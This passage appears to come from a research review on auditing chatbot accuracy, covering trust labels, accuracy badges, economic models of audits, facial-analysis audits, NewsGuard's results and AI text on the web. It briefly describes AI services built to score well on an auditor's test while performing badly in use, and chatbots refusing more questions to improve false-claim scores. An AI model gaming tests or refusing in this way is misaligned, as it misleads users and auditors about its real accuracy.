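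These experiments come closer to testing calibration because people's trust in the products followed the order of the grades. Presentation also affected trust in the 2025 study, where people trusted products more when the grade came as text than when a graphic gave the same information.

An overall grade can still mislead people about accuracy. The 2026 label drew on seven criteria for trustworthy AI, so a chatbot with excellent privacy and poor accuracy might get a middle grade. A separate grade for accuracy would be more useful to someone asking about medicine.

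Pfeuffer also argues that grades avoid a problem with pass labels, where people can't tell whether an unlabelled product failed its assessment or never had one. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a certified system put less trust in an uncertified one, whereas Pfeuffer's participants gave unlabelled products the benefit of the doubt. This may be because De Almeida and colleagues told people that the uncertified system had no label, while participants in Pfeuffer's 2025 study gave their first ratings before they learned about the grades.

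It is reasonable to trust an uncertified service less if it failed an audit, but not if its provider is a small company that couldn't afford one. An audit system that relied on labels would need a visible "not yet assessed" category, or cheap basic audits for small providers.

### Telling people how accurate an AI is

Two experiments gave people information about an AI's accuracy and then measured what they did, with money at stake. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 Americans read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts. They then saw an AI's guess for each one and could keep their own answer or switch. A correct final answer on a randomly chosen transcript earned them $3.

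The AI adviser's guesses came from OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers picked the transcripts so that the adviser was right on one of the five for some participants and on two or three for others. About half of the participants learned their adviser's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switched: not told | Switched: told | Final score: not told | Final score: told | Change from own guesses: not told | Change from own guesses: told |
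|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| **40%** | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% | −2 points | +2 points |
| **60%** | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% | +10 points | +10 points |

People who didn't know their adviser's accuracy switched about equally often whichever adviser they had. On average, they expected it to be right on three transcripts out of five, which was true only of the best adviser. Knowing the accuracy made people's reliance better calibrated. It cut switching by about a third for the two weaker advisers and made no significant difference for the best one.

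The benefit to their final scores is less certain. With the worst adviser, people who didn't know its accuracy scored five points lower than on their first guesses, while those who knew it lost nothing. But the two groups' final scores were almost the same, at 26% and 25%, because the uninformed group happened to start with better guesses. The gain was clearest with the middle adviser, where informed participants finished significantly higher.

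Even informed participants made too little use of the best adviser. They could have scored 60% by always submitting its guess, but they scored only 46%. On average, they were about 60% confident in their own guesses, while people with these transcripts got about 37% right. If people overestimate themselves this much, knowing how accurate the AI is won't be enough for them to judge when to follow it.

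The accuracy figure in this experiment was also unusually relevant, because it described the AI's performance on the same five transcripts the participant was judging. An auditor's figure comes from test questions, and a service may do worse on the questions its users ask.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built that problem into their experiment. They had 330 people make 30 decisions each about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could decide themselves or leave it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, which economists call "lemons", 15%.

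Some participants saw an accuracy badge for each system. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, which imitated products that do well on a benchmark but badly in use. The researchers also varied how many of the ten systems were lemons.

The badges changed which systems people chose but did not significantly change how often they used AI. Participants who saw badges got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten when three of the ten systems were lemons, and about 0.8 more when six were. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to rule out chance.

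The badge became less useful because, with nine lemons, three of the four systems with high scores were bad. Someone who picked at random from those four would get the right answer only about a third of the time:

*(1/4 × 90%) + (3/4 × 15%) ≈ 34%*

That is much worse than the roughly 55% the researchers expected people to score on their own. A published accuracy score can therefore do harm if many providers have learned to do well on the auditor's test without improving their service. Keeping the test questions secret and changing them regularly protects users from this harm, as well as protecting the audit.

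Another 30 participants faced nine lemons but also saw a rating of each system's data quality. With both pieces of information, they could identify the one good system with certainty. They almost always chose it when they used AI, but they used AI for only 57.7% of their decisions. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had always used the good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI.

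Participants learned after every decision whether it had been right, but those without badges barely improved their estimates of how many systems were lemons. Chatbot users get much less feedback, which supports the basic case for audits, but the experiment also shows that people don't make full use of audit results.

None of these studies followed users of a real chatbot before and after a real audit. Erlei and colleagues cite field evidence from other industries, including research in which hygiene grades led customers to choose cleaner restaurants. Accuracy grades might also help people choose an AI service, but users would still have to decide whether to check each answer, a decision diners don't usually face with each dish.

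### Cues attached to a single answer

Uncertainty statements and source labels appear next to an answer, when the user is deciding whether to rely on it. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both together on 200 people aged 60 or over in China. All participants saw screenshots of the same two chatbot answers, one about a service or travel decision and the other about sleep and tiredness. Half saw the answers with source labels, a note that the answers might be incomplete, and advice to check authoritative sources.

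Participants' intention to check averaged 4.72 on a seven-point scale with the cues and 4.41 without them. The cues also made the chatbot seem slightly less trustworthy (5.20 against 5.39), but participants' intention to rely on its answers hardly changed. When participants could open a panel of source information, 42% of those who had seen the cues did so, compared with 27% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, this gap could have been due to chance.

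Cues of this kind encourage checking and slightly reduce trust, which is nearly the opposite of a certification label's effect. But this experiment doesn't show that they improve calibration either. The same warning appeared on both answers, and the answers were deliberately cautious, so the study couldn't test whether people became better at spotting wrong ones. Yu and colleagues report an improvement in a "trust calibration index", but they calculate it by subtracting people's intention to check from their intention to rely, so it would improve even if an answer was right and needed no checking.

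The source labels were generic phrases such as "authoritative source A", with no real source behind them. That was reasonable for an experiment using screenshots, but in a real product such a label would look like evidence without providing any. Yu and colleagues also tested the labels and the warning together, so it is unclear which of them prompted the checking.

A cue can help people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones only if it varies with the answer. The chatbot's stated confidence could be such a cue, but only if it is accurate. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of people who worked with an overconfident AI noticed the overconfidence. People in the overconfident AI group relied on its advice when they shouldn't have 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people whose AI stated its confidence accurately.

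An auditor can detect the overconfidence that those users missed, and the provider can then correct the cue. Users would benefit without reading the audit. The provider can also correct source labels if the auditor has tested whether the cited sources support the claims. Making these corrections may be a better use of an audit than putting a seal on the home page, because they improve the information people see when they decide whether to check an answer.

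### How a pass label could increase errors

A label can be completely truthful and still leave people with more wrong answers than before. Take someone who asks a chatbot 1,000 questions, of which it answers 90% correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the user picks which answers to check at random, that checking always reveals a mistake, and that the user accepts everything else. Then:

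*errors accepted = questions × error rate × (1 − share of answers checked)*

The table uses invented figures for checking, because none of the label experiments measured how much people check.

| Situation | Accuracy | Answers checked | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No label** | 90% | 40% | 60 |
| **Pass label, less checking** | 90% | 15% | 85 |
| **Pass label, no checking** | 90% | 0% | 100 |
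| **Less accurate service, no label** | 80% | 40% | 120 |

If the label leads the user to check 15% of answers instead of 40%, accepted errors rise from 60 to 85, although the service's accuracy has not changed. The user saves 250 checks and accepts 25 more errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Fewer checks are not always a sign of overreliance, because a user who had been checking far too much might be right to check less.

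The label can also help by persuading people to change services. Suppose someone checks 40% of the answers from a service that is 80% accurate, and so accepts 120 errors per 1,000 answers. If they move to a 90% accurate service and stop checking, they will accept 100. But if the old service was 85% accurate, they accepted only 90 errors there, so the same move would leave them worse off. The leading chatbots can be closer in accuracy than that, as they were in the EBU's news test. When services are this similar, a change in how much people check can easily matter more than which service they choose.

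More specific results could help users catch more errors while checking fewer answers. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 questions are about benefits, where the chatbot is right 70% of the time, and the other 800 are on subjects where it is right 95% of the time. It makes 60 errors on benefits and 40 on everything else, so its overall accuracy is still 90%. A user who knows only the overall figure and checks 400 answers at random will catch about 40 errors. A user who knows the chatbot is weak on benefits could check 150 of the benefits answers and catch about 45.

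The second user does less than half the checking and still accepts fewer errors, which no simple pass label could achieve. The provider could make this easier by showing the audited accuracy for benefits next to each answer on the subject, so that people don't have to look for the report. Testing 200 questions about benefits would give a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is precise enough to warn people to check answers on this subject.

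## Do audits make providers more accurate?

Providers have a commercial reason to fix errors that lose them customers or money. Many chatbot errors do neither, because nobody notices them. An audit could give providers a reason to fix these errors by exposing them, but only if users, courts or regulators then react. Two economic models from March 2026 describe the conditions under which better quality would be profitable. Evidence from other industries suggests that companies do respond to public audits, mostly in the areas the auditor measured, but there is very little evidence about chatbots.

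### When buyers cannot judge quality

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models a market with two AI providers. Each decides whether to offer a basic service or a reliable one, which makes fewer errors but is slower and more expensive to run. AI is a credence good in this model, meaning that most users can't tell which service is more reliable. A provider that chooses the reliable service can buy certification, which the paper defines broadly enough to include third-party audits. The providers then set their prices.

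The values in the table are invented for illustration and share an arbitrary scale.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ***v*** | What a user gains from the reliable service's fewer errors | 1 |
| ***ℓ*** | What a user loses because it is slower | 0.2 |
| ***c*** | Extra cost of serving each user reliably | 0.2 |
| ***F*** | Fixed cost of developing the reliable service | Varies |
| ***t*** | Strength of users' other reasons for preferring a provider, such as a familiar interface | 1 |
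| ***x*** | Amount of certification the provider buys | Provider's choice |
| ***k*** | Expense of certification (*x* units cost *kx*²/2) | 1 |
| ***λ₀*** | Share of users who can understand certification to begin with | 0.2 or 0.8 |
| ***ρ*** | How much each unit of certification adds to that share | 0.5 |

The share of users who recognise the better service is:

*λ(x) = λ₀ + ρx*

Everyone notices that the reliable service is slow, but only these users notice that it is reliable. Its average perceived advantage is therefore:

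*Δ = λ(x)v − ℓ*

If 28% of users understand the certificate, the perceived advantage is 0.28 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.08. The real advantage, which every user of the service gets, is 0.8.

The reliable provider's market share depends on this perceived advantage and on the two prices:

*share = 1/2 + (Δ − its price + its rival's price) / 2t*

Zhang and colleagues work out the prices and the amount of certification that would maximise profit. Before fixed costs, the most the reliable provider can earn is:

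*k(3t − c − ℓ + λ₀v)² / (2(9tk − ρ²v²))*

The table applies these formulas to two markets, one where 20% of users can understand certification at the start and one where 80% can.

| | 20% understand | 80% understand |
|---|---|---|
| **Share who understand after certification** | 28% | 90% |
| **Perceived advantage** | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| **Reliable provider's price** | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| **Basic provider's price** | 1.04 | 0.83 |
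| **Reliable provider's market share** | 48% | 58% |
| **Its profit before fixed costs** | 0.448 | 0.661 |
| **Its profit if both providers stay basic** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If 20% of users can understand certification at the start, a provider that switched to the reliable service would earn less than before, even if developing it cost nothing. If 80% can, switching pays as long as the fixed cost is below about 0.16. With free development, the provider breaks even when the share is about 36%.

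### The quality trap

Users of the reliable service make fewer mistakes whether or not they understood the certificate, but the provider can charge extra only to the extent that users recognise the benefit. Its profit can therefore be too small to justify offering the service. In this "quality trap", as Zhang and colleagues call it, neither provider offers the reliable service, although total welfare (users' benefits minus all the costs) would be higher if one of them did.

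The trap occurs at every fixed cost up to about 0.28 in the 20% market, and at fixed costs from about 0.16 to 0.34 in the 80% market. Better understanding narrows this range but doesn't eliminate the trap.

An audit regime could help by making certification cheaper, clearer or more familiar. In the 20% market, halving the cost of certification raises the reliable provider's profit from 0.448 to 0.461, and doubling *ρ*, the effect of each unit, raises it to 0.490. Both are still below the 0.5 it earns by staying basic. A regime would help more by getting people used to one simple grade that every chatbot carries, which raises *λ₀*.

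The model leaves out some things that matter for audits. It assumes certification is always truthful, so no provider can get a good certificate for a bad service. Certification is also voluntary, and if both providers offer the reliable service, neither buys it because it would no longer win customers from the other. A compulsory audit would continue in that case and could catch a provider that later let its quality slip, but the model excludes this possibility because each provider chooses its quality only once.

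### Why users stop checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and providers who deal with each other over many rounds. It defines trust as checking less, from verifying every answer (no trust) to verifying none (complete trust). Each provider is either safe or unsafe throughout, where "safe" means that it complies with safety rules. Applying the model to accuracy means treating an unreliable chatbot as unsafe, which goes beyond what the paper studied.

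Take a provider that gains 4 in each round from a user who keeps using its product. Safety costs it 1 per round, the penalty for being unsafe is 0.5, and there are 10 rounds. Its average earnings per round are:

| | Safe provider | Unsafe provider |
|---|---|---|
| **User never checks** | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| **User checks every round** | 4 − 1 = 3 | (4 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.35 |

A user who checks discovers the problem in the first round and leaves, so the unsafe provider earns money once instead of ten times. Being unsafe pays only if enough users never check. On these figures that point comes when about 84% of users have stopped:

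*0.84 × 3.5 + 0.16 × 0.35 ≈ 3*

One careful user in six is therefore enough to keep providers safe, and everyone else benefits from their checks. But when providers are safe, users who check do slightly worse than those who don't. If a safe product is worth 4 to its user and each check reduces that by 0.1, a user who checks gets 3.9 and a user who doesn't gets 4. Users in the model tend to copy whoever is doing better, so checking dies out, and providers can then profit from neglecting safety.

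Users return to checking only when the danger justifies the expense. In the settings that Bashir and colleagues use, an unsafe product is worth −0.8 to its user. Someone who checks suffers this in one round out of ten and so avoids an average loss of 0.72 per round. Checking is worthwhile if:

*chance that the provider is unsafe × 0.72 > cost of a check*

If checking has a cost of 0.1, users should start checking again when 14% of providers are unsafe. At a cost of 0.5, they would wait until 69% are unsafe, and at 1 checking would never be worthwhile. The simulations followed a similar pattern. When the cost was low, providers became safe and stayed safe. At 0.5, the market alternated between safe and unsafe periods, and at 1 most users eventually stopped using the technology while providers remained unsafe.

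Bashir and colleagues identify three long-run outcomes: safe products that people use widely, unsafe products that people use widely, and unsafe products that people avoid. The safe outcome is stable when the penalty for being unsafe exceeds the cost of safety. In the example above, the penalty is 0.5 and the cost is 1, so only users' vigilance keeps providers' products safe.

Some simulated users checked every round until they had seen three safe ones in a row, and then checked only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe provider, this takes on average fewer than half as many checks as constant checking, and it helped keep providers safe as long as checks were cheap. The simulation probably makes this strategy look better than it is, because its providers can't behave well for three rounds and then cut corners. A real company could do so by replacing the model behind its chatbot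 once users trust it.

### How an audit could make checking cheaper

Bashir and colleagues recommend "accessible audits" as a way to reduce the cost of checking, but their model doesn't contain an auditor, so what follows is inferred from it. If a user's cost of checking falls from 0.5 for investigating a service to 0.05 for reading a current audit result, checking becomes worthwhile when 7% of providers are unsafe instead of 69%. More users would stay alert, and unsafe providers would lose customers sooner.

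This works only if the audit reveals what users would have found by investigating themselves. A report on a model that the provider has since replaced would not do that. Users who stop checking answers after reading the report may also accept more errors, as they may with a pass label.

In Bashir and colleagues' model, anyone who pays for a check learns the truth, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' model many users never learn it. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) makes a stronger assumption than either, that users always notice a false answer and leave for good. It models companies that buy answers from AI developers, verify them and resell them. The risk of losing future income is enough to make these companies verify, and they do so more carefully when more of their users have a lot to lose from an error. In a numerical example, once high-stakes users make up just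 over a quarter of the market, the reseller also switches to an AI model that costs six times as much and hallucinates in 13% of cases instead of 20%.

Which assumption is right depends on the question. A programmer notices at once when code crashes, but the mother who never hears of the Scottish payment doesn't know that the answer left something out. Audits can add the most in areas like benefits, where customers won't punish a bad service on their own.

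### Journalists, paid auditors and model suppliers

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) includes commentators in its model, such as journalists, who can either investigate a developer or guess whether it is safe. If they all investigate and users follow their advice, unsafe developers sell nothing. Developers then profit more from being safe, even without a government penalty, provided that sales are worth more than safety costs.

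Whether commentators bother to investigate is another matter. They gain by it if:

*share of users who follow their advice × chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + damage from being wrong) > cost of investigating*

If half of all guesses are wrong, and the reward for being right and the damage from being wrong are both worth 1, then investigating is worth up to 1 to commentators when every user follows their advice. When only 40% of users do, it is worth no more than 0.4. In the simulations, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when commentators gained little from being right and lost little from being wrong. This is a concern for chatbot testing because good tests are expensive, and a dramatic headline from a small test may attract just as many readers.

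*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a system of paid auditors for add-ons to language models. Auditors put down a deposit and vote on each case. The winning side earns a reward, and the losing side forfeits part of its deposit. In a simulation with 15 honest auditors and 5 malicious ones, honest auditors' funds grew from 100 to 189 over 600 rounds. Auditors who were right 80% of the time reached 148, while the malicious ones ended with almost nothing.

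The system depends on most auditors being honest, because it treats the majority's verdict as the truth. That would be risky for accuracy audits. If most firms asked a chatbot only easy questions, they would agree that it was accurate, and a firm that asked hard questions would lose its deposit. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by paying auditors according to how closely their readings matched independent re-measurements.

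Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, looks at companies that build products on another company's model, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. Both the model's provider and its business customers can spend money on reducing harmful errors, which in this paper include unqualified advice. The provider may spend too little because it receives only part of the benefit. An audit that enforces a minimum makes the provider spend more. Its customers may respond by spending less, but the combined effort doesn't fall. If the minimum is too strict, though, the provider may leave the market.

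Tsoy assumes that audits work perfectly and that enforcing them doesn't distort anyone's incentives. Therefore, none of these models is evidence that real auditors find errors or that real companies fix them.

### Facial analysis after a public audit

The best-known evidence of companies responding to an AI audit comes from facial analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men from women in photographs. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos.

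| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* | Error rate in *Actionable Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| **Face++** | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| **IBM** | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| **Amazon** | Not tested | 31.4% |
| **Kairos** | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies *Gender Shades* named had released new versions, and their biggest improvements were for the group the audit had publicised. Amazon and Kairos, which had faced no such publicity, still made many more errors. This is good evidence that the audit mattered, but not proof, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the same way before, and they may already have been further behind.

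*Actionable Auditing* also drew attention to Amazon's errors, and Amazon then improved. *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit of several facial recognition tasks, found that Amazon and Microsoft both had the smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. Both companies had released updates after those earlier results. The paper suggests that public audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test.

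This would be a serious limit for chatbots, which answer questions on almost anything, whereas gender classification in these tests is a single task with two possible answers. A provider could correct its chatbot's answers about Scottish maternity payments within a day of a bad report and leave hundreds of similar mistakes in place. Microsoft may already have done something like this when its search engine stopped showing AI summaries for the questions that NPR had reported as failures. NPR's account doesn't show whether Microsoft also fixed the cause.

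Companies can also respond to an audit by withdrawing a feature. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how outside researchers and Twitter's own staff found that the site's automatic image-cropping tool favoured white faces. Twitter admitted the problem and stopped using the tool for most image previews. A chatbot provider could similarly make its chatbot decline questions on a subject. This would remove the errors, but it would help users only if they could find a better answer elsewhere.

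Audits don't always need publicity to have an effect. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems in AI models before release, which the developers then addressed. Those tests concerned safety rather than accuracy, but they suggest that some faults persist because the company doesn't know about them, and that a private report can be enough to get them fixed. The economic models don't cover this possibility, since their providers choose low quality deliberately.

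### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of a public rating that improves quality. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurants to display their inspection grades in the window. The cards need almost no explanation, so in Zhang and colleagues' terms, nearly every customer can understand the certificate. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

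The cards' effect on illness now looks doubtful. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, re-examined it with more data. California's largest recorded salmonella outbreak had hit the southern part of the state before the cards appeared, so illness there would have fallen anyway as the outbreak ended. The paper found the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

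A drop in illnesses is stronger evidence that restaurant inspections work than a rise in inspection scores. Scores may rise because restaurants have become cleaner, but also because restaurants have learned what inspectors look for, or because inspectors have become reluctant to give a grade that would drive customers away. Similarly, a chatbot's audit score can rise without its users getting fewer wrong answers.

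### Why an improvement may have another cause

A chatbot may score better in a second audit even if the first did not lead its provider to improve it. Providers release new models every few months, and these may be more accurate for reasons unrelated to any audit. The second round of questions may also be easier. The chatbot may find the auditor's published corrections through web search, although Full Fact found that several models gave misinformation even after its fact checks were online.

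Regression to the mean also makes naming the worst performer look more effective than it is. If ten equally good chatbots take a short test, one will finish last through bad luck, and it will probably do better next time whatever its provider does.

A comparison group deals with most of these problems. If an auditor names one chatbot and not another, the estimated effect of naming is:

*(change in the named chatbot's error rate) − (change in the other's)*

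If the named chatbot's error rate falls from 20% to 12% and the other's falls from 18% to 13%, the audit's estimated effect is a drop of three percentage points, not eight. This estimate assumes that the two would have improved equally without the audit. It will be too low if the second provider reads the report and fixes the same fault.

### Did chatbots improve after NewsGuard named them?

NewsGuard's decision to name companies comes closest to testing whether audits make chatbot providers more accurate. In September 2025, after a year of anonymous results, NewsGuard (2025) published each chatbot's score, explaining that "the stakes have grown too high".

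NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the rate of false answers fell from 35% to just over 28% by January 2026, the next round with a published figure. That fall of almost seven points is about the size of the margin of error, even if every answer is treated as independent. The true margin is wider because each round covers only ten claims.

The results had varied more than this before NewsGuard named any providers. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the "fail rate", which combines false answers with failures to answer, was 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. It rose to 35% in August. NewsGuard attributes the high rate in June partly to fast-moving news, when false claims spread before reliable reports were available. The rate could therefore fall in a month with less breaking news even if providers had not become more accurate.

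The products changed too. NewsGuard tested ChatGPT-5 in August and ChatGPT-5.2 in January, and added DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. Such changes can shift individual scores a lot. The Decoder reports that Perplexity corrected every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. NewsGuard kept the public results anonymous throughout that period.

Scores for each chatbot after September 2025 would be more informative, since they could show whether the worst performers improved most. NewsGuard's public pages for January and May 2026 don't include them. Even with those scores, there would be no comparison group, because NewsGuard named all ten chatbots at once. The published figures therefore can't show whether naming the chatbots made them more accurate.

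Whether an audit shows improvement can depend on the measure it uses. When chatbots stopped refusing to answer, their share of false answers rose, but their fail rate, which also counts refusals, fell. A provider worried about headlines on false claims could improve its result by refusing more questions, whereas headlines about the fail rate would give it a reason to answer more.

### Audits, liability and minimum standards

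Governments can give providers a more direct incentive to be accurate by making them compensate people for errors or by banning services that fall below an accuracy standard.

| Policy | Effect on the provider | What it depends on | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published audits** | Reliable services attract more customers | Users who understand the results and act on them | Too few users respond |
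| **Liability** | Errors cost money | Victims who discover the error and can prove the harm | Needless refusals and fewer useful products |
| **Minimum standard** | It cannot sell a service below the standard | A regulator who can measure accuracy | Loss of cheap, fast services that are good enough for minor tasks |

Liability doesn't require users to understand anything about quality in advance. In Zhang and colleagues' model, it gives the reliable service a cost advantage equal to the compensation that service avoids. In the market where 20% of users understand certification, the reliable service would break even with about 0.16 in avoided compensation per user if development were free, or about 0.44 with a development cost of 0.1.

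But liability also has a credence-good problem, because people who never discover an error don't sue. If one victim in fifty finds out and wins full compensation, the provider expects to pay for only 2% of the harm. Audits could help reveal systematic faults that individual victims wouldn't spot.

A minimum standard avoids relying on either customers or victims. If it forces both providers to offer the reliable service, welfare changes by:

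*v − ℓ − c − 2F*

With the values used earlier, this is 0.6 − 2*F*, so the standard is worthwhile if developing the service costs each provider less than 0.3. For a low-stakes use such as suggesting film titles, the gain from fewer errors might be 0.3 instead of 1. The standard would then do harm even if development were free, because users would pay more and wait longer for reliability they hardly need. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer separate standards for particular uses, such as medicine or legal research, over a single rule for every AI service.

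Both policies need someone to measure accuracy, so they would increase the demand for audits. They would also give audits more force, as the regulator's penalties probably did in Gujarat. Similarly, in Bashir and colleagues' model, providers stay safe after users stop checking only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing liability for providers that meet certain audit requirements. This would reward a company for accuracy even if few of its customers read audit reports. It would also make a bad audit more harmful, since a company that passed an easy test would get legal protection along with its certificate. A safer version would limit the protection to subjects the auditor had tested, and end it when the provider replaced the model.

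## Can audits protect the accuracy of the wider web?

No published study appears to have measured whether auditing an AI service makes the web more accurate. The argument that audits would help depends on a feedback loop in which AI services draw on the web and also change what people publish there. Researchers have measured several parts of this loop, but not whether it makes the web less accurate overall.

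### How the loop works

Suppose a chatbot reads an old page and tells a parenting blogger that mothers in Scotland can still claim the Sure Start Maternity Grant, and the blogger publishes the answer. Another chatbot then finds both pages and treats them as two sources that agree, although the blog post is based on the old page. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) compares this to the game of telephone, where each retelling can add a mistake.

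A developer may also collect both pages to train its next model. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes research in which a small model started with a passage about medieval churches and, after nine generations of training on earlier models' output, was producing lists of jackrabbits. Developers can mix in text written by people, which prevents this decay under some conditions.

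The loop also affects publishers' income. When an AI service answers a question on its own page, the reader has less reason to visit the site that supplied the information. The site then earns less and may do less original reporting, which leaves AI services with poorer material. Mitra and colleagues call this the "paradox of reuse".

### AI-written pages as sources

About 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated this in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) from 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, correcting for errors by AI-text detectors. The share has recently grown by about eight percentage points a year. It is 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central sites.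 These figures measure how common AI text is, not how much of the web is wrong, and an AI-edited page about a hair salon, for example, probably does little harm.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (*Synthetic Sources?*, 2026) tested whether AI search tools cite AI-written pages. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the interfaces ordinary users see. The tools cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified about 16% of those 19,154 as AI-written.

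The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because it matches a calculation that includes sources whose text the researchers couldn't extract. Health had the highest share of any topic in the detailed results, at 16.3%, but the paper's introduction gives the environment as the highest.

Pangram made no false accusations against 200 texts by people. But it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. If it missed cited sources at the same rate and raised no false alarms, the true share would be:

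*16% / (1 − 0.314) ≈ 23%*

This correction is rough because nobody confirmed that AI had written all 105 articles. It would put the share of AI text among cited sources close to the share on the web as a whole, which suggests that the tools do little to filter out such text. The comparison is also loose, because the two studies cover different pages.

Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the AI-written sources were accurate. Some were on US government sites, including a medical research archive. About 97% of the AI-written sources came from outside the 25 most-cited sites, so an auditor who checked only those 25 would miss nearly all of them.

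### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

The researchers scored the credibility of the cited sites from 0 to 1, with a measure that combines several expert and public ratings. Each row of the table covers only searches that had scored sites on both sides of the comparison, so the averages for overviews vary slightly from row to row.

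| Search results in the comparison | Overview's sources | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| **First result** | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| **First three** | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| **First five** | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| **First ten** | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| **Whole first page** | 0.728 | 0.618 |

Overviews draw on sources that are better than the results page as a whole but slightly worse than the top link. Many sites had no credibility score, and over half of the links in the ordinary results went to such sites.

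Xu and colleagues also used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They did not mention 7.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%. For the rest of the unsupported claims, the pages contradicted one another. People checked 100 of the model's classifications and agreed with 98.

The 11% figure measures citation support, not accuracy, and it may be too high because the researchers did not collect social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts had also changed before the researchers could save the cited pages. Cited pages supported 94.8% of health claims, which is better than average.

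The credibility of the sources was only weakly related to how faithfully the overviews represented them. Google could therefore choose better sources and still leave much of the problem unsolved.

### Do lost visits mean less reporting?

AI Overviews reduce visits to other sites. In an experiment with over 1,000 people in early 2026, researchers used a browser extension to remove the overviews for some users at random. When an overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%, according to the researchers' account in ProMarket. Agarwal (2026) adds that clicks on Google's sponsored links did not change. The links inside overviews do little to make up for publishers' lost visits, since *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people very rarely click them.

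The effect on a single site can be much smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with the German and French versions of the same articles before and after Google introduced overviews in the United States. The English versions lost about 5% of their search visits relative to the German and French ones, or roughly 100 million a month. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, and overviews appear for only some searches, so the loss among people who saw an overview was probably larger.

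It is harder to show that publishers then produce less. Xu and colleagues found advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited, so a lost visit often means lost income. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, which led it to cut 21% of its staff. But Google introduced overviews only in May 2024, so they can't explain the whole fall.

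Evidence from other sites is mixed. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, after ChatGPT's launch. They also cite a study that found more comments on Reddit after AI Overviews arrived, perhaps because the overviews often link to Reddit. Counts of questions and comments do not show whether the posts are accurate.

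### Attempts to influence AI answers

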